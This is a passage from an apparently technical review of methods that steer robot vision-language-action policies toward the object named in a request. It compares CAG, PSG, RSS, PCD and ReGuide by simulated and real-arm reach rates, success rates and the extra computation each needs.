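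CAG's small average loss on moved objects comes mostly from LIBERO-Goal, where its reach rate fell from 75.8% to 66.8%. It also lost nine points on the original tasks. On Fang and colleagues' real arm, CAG did not reduce success on the practised requests, with 36 successes in 40 trials compared with 34 without it. That arm used the separate model, though, and its tasks were mostly short. In simulation, CAG with a blank instruction lost the most on the longer tasks, falling from 92.4% to 73.0%.

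The two groups' results for CAG are compatible because they mostly come from different tests. Fang and colleagues changed the request and left the objects in place, so the main influence to overcome was usually the scene. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on three of the LIBERO-CF suites, CAG raised the reach rate from 17.7% to 24.7%. The rate was 30.9% with PSG and 30.7% with CAG using the separate model. In the suite where the requests mostly name former background objects, CAG did slightly better than PSG.

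### What PSG leaves unsolved

Even with PSG, 59% of the trials with moved grocery items failed, and the results varied widely by item. The gripper closed on the moved butter and orange juice every time and on the milk in 46 of 50 trials, up from none. Across the salad dressing, ketchup, tomato sauce and BBQ sauce, it closed on the right item once in 200 trials.

PSG can only amplify an ability that the policy already has. The BBQ sauce's name barely draws pi-0.5's attention to the bottle, so v_g doesn't reliably point toward it, and multiplying v_g by five doesn't help. On pi-0, where object names mostly fail to pick out the right part of the image, PSG raised the count from 0 to 6 of 500 trials, and none of those trials finished the task.

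Distance is another limit. In LIBERO-Goal scenes with the target more than 30 cm from its training place, PSG raised the reach rate from 24% to 50%, but only 13% of trials finished the task. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing v_g with a push toward the object's true position, taken from the simulator. The arm then reached the object in 81% of trials but finished the task in only 18%. At shorter distances, too, the arm can reach the right object and still fail the task. With PSG, it went to the orange juice in all 50 trials but got it into the basket in only seven.

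Zhang and colleagues chose a and b using 11 tasks and ten starting arrangements that also appear in the evaluation, which could inflate the results. To check this, they ran 280 trials that shared neither a task nor a starting arrangement with the tuning. In those trials, the reach rate rose from 18.2% to 42.5% and the success rate from 13.9% to 28.2%, a smaller gain than on the full set but still a large one. The exact value of a mattered little. With b at 1, the gripper closed on the right item in 98 to 107 of 200 trials for values of a from 1 to 8, compared with 42 for the unmodified policy. All of these tests were in simulation, so nobody yet knows how PSG would perform on a real arm.

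RSS did better than PSG on moved grocery items and changed requests, and it reached the moved BBQ sauce in 49 of 50 trials. On LIBERO-Goal, PSG did better, with a reach rate of 87.0% against 66.8% for RSS. RSS subtracts the whole instruction's effect at the same scale as CAG, which barely helped with moved groceries, so RSS's advantage probably comes from its retraining. Zhang and colleagues could have settled this by testing the retrained policy without the subtraction, but they didn't. Even with retraining, RSS never reached the moved ketchup or the chocolate pudding, while PSG reached the pudding in 24 of 50 trials.

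### The cost of running the policy several times

Each correction needs extra passes through the network before the arm can move. The times below come from different computers, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Method | Information withheld | Also needs | Seconds per decision, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCD on pi-0 | The target object | Programs that find, track and paint out the object | 0.66, then 1.09 |
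| CAG on pi-0.5 | The instruction | Nothing | 0.080, then 0.127 |
| CAG on pi-0.5, separate model | The instruction | A second trained model | 0.080, then 0.133 |
| PSG on pi-0.5 | Two routes, one at a time | Access to the network's internals | 0.15 to 0.17, then about 0.25 |

PSG processes the images and the instruction twice instead of once and computes 30 velocities per decision instead of ten. CAG's separate model nearly doubles the memory needed, from 8.5 to 16.5 gigabytes. On a real arm, most of the time goes into the movement itself, which partly hides the delay from extra computation, and PCD lengthened successful tasks by 24%. But the arm still reacts later if someone bumps the cup.

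### Taking over the reach

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* that CAG and RSS only reweight what the policy already proposes, so they can't move the hand to an object that none of those proposals would reach. PSG's failure with the BBQ sauce fits this argument. Their alternative, ReGuide, needs no retraining, but a separate program has to supply the position of every object. ReGuide works out where the policy's next movements would take the hand. If they lead to the wrong object, it moves the hand near the right one and then returns control to the policy. It takes the hand's height and orientation from the demonstrations, so that the policy resumes from a familiar pose. A simple push toward the object doesn't do this, which may be one reason so few of the pushed trials in the PSG study finished.

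ReGuide's largest gains in success rate were 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75.0 on a real arm. In the simulated tests, which changed one element of a familiar task at a time, the unmodified pi-0.5 succeeded in 39.0% of trials. Like Vo and colleagues' method, ReGuide cannot choose objects more accurately than the separate program that finds them.
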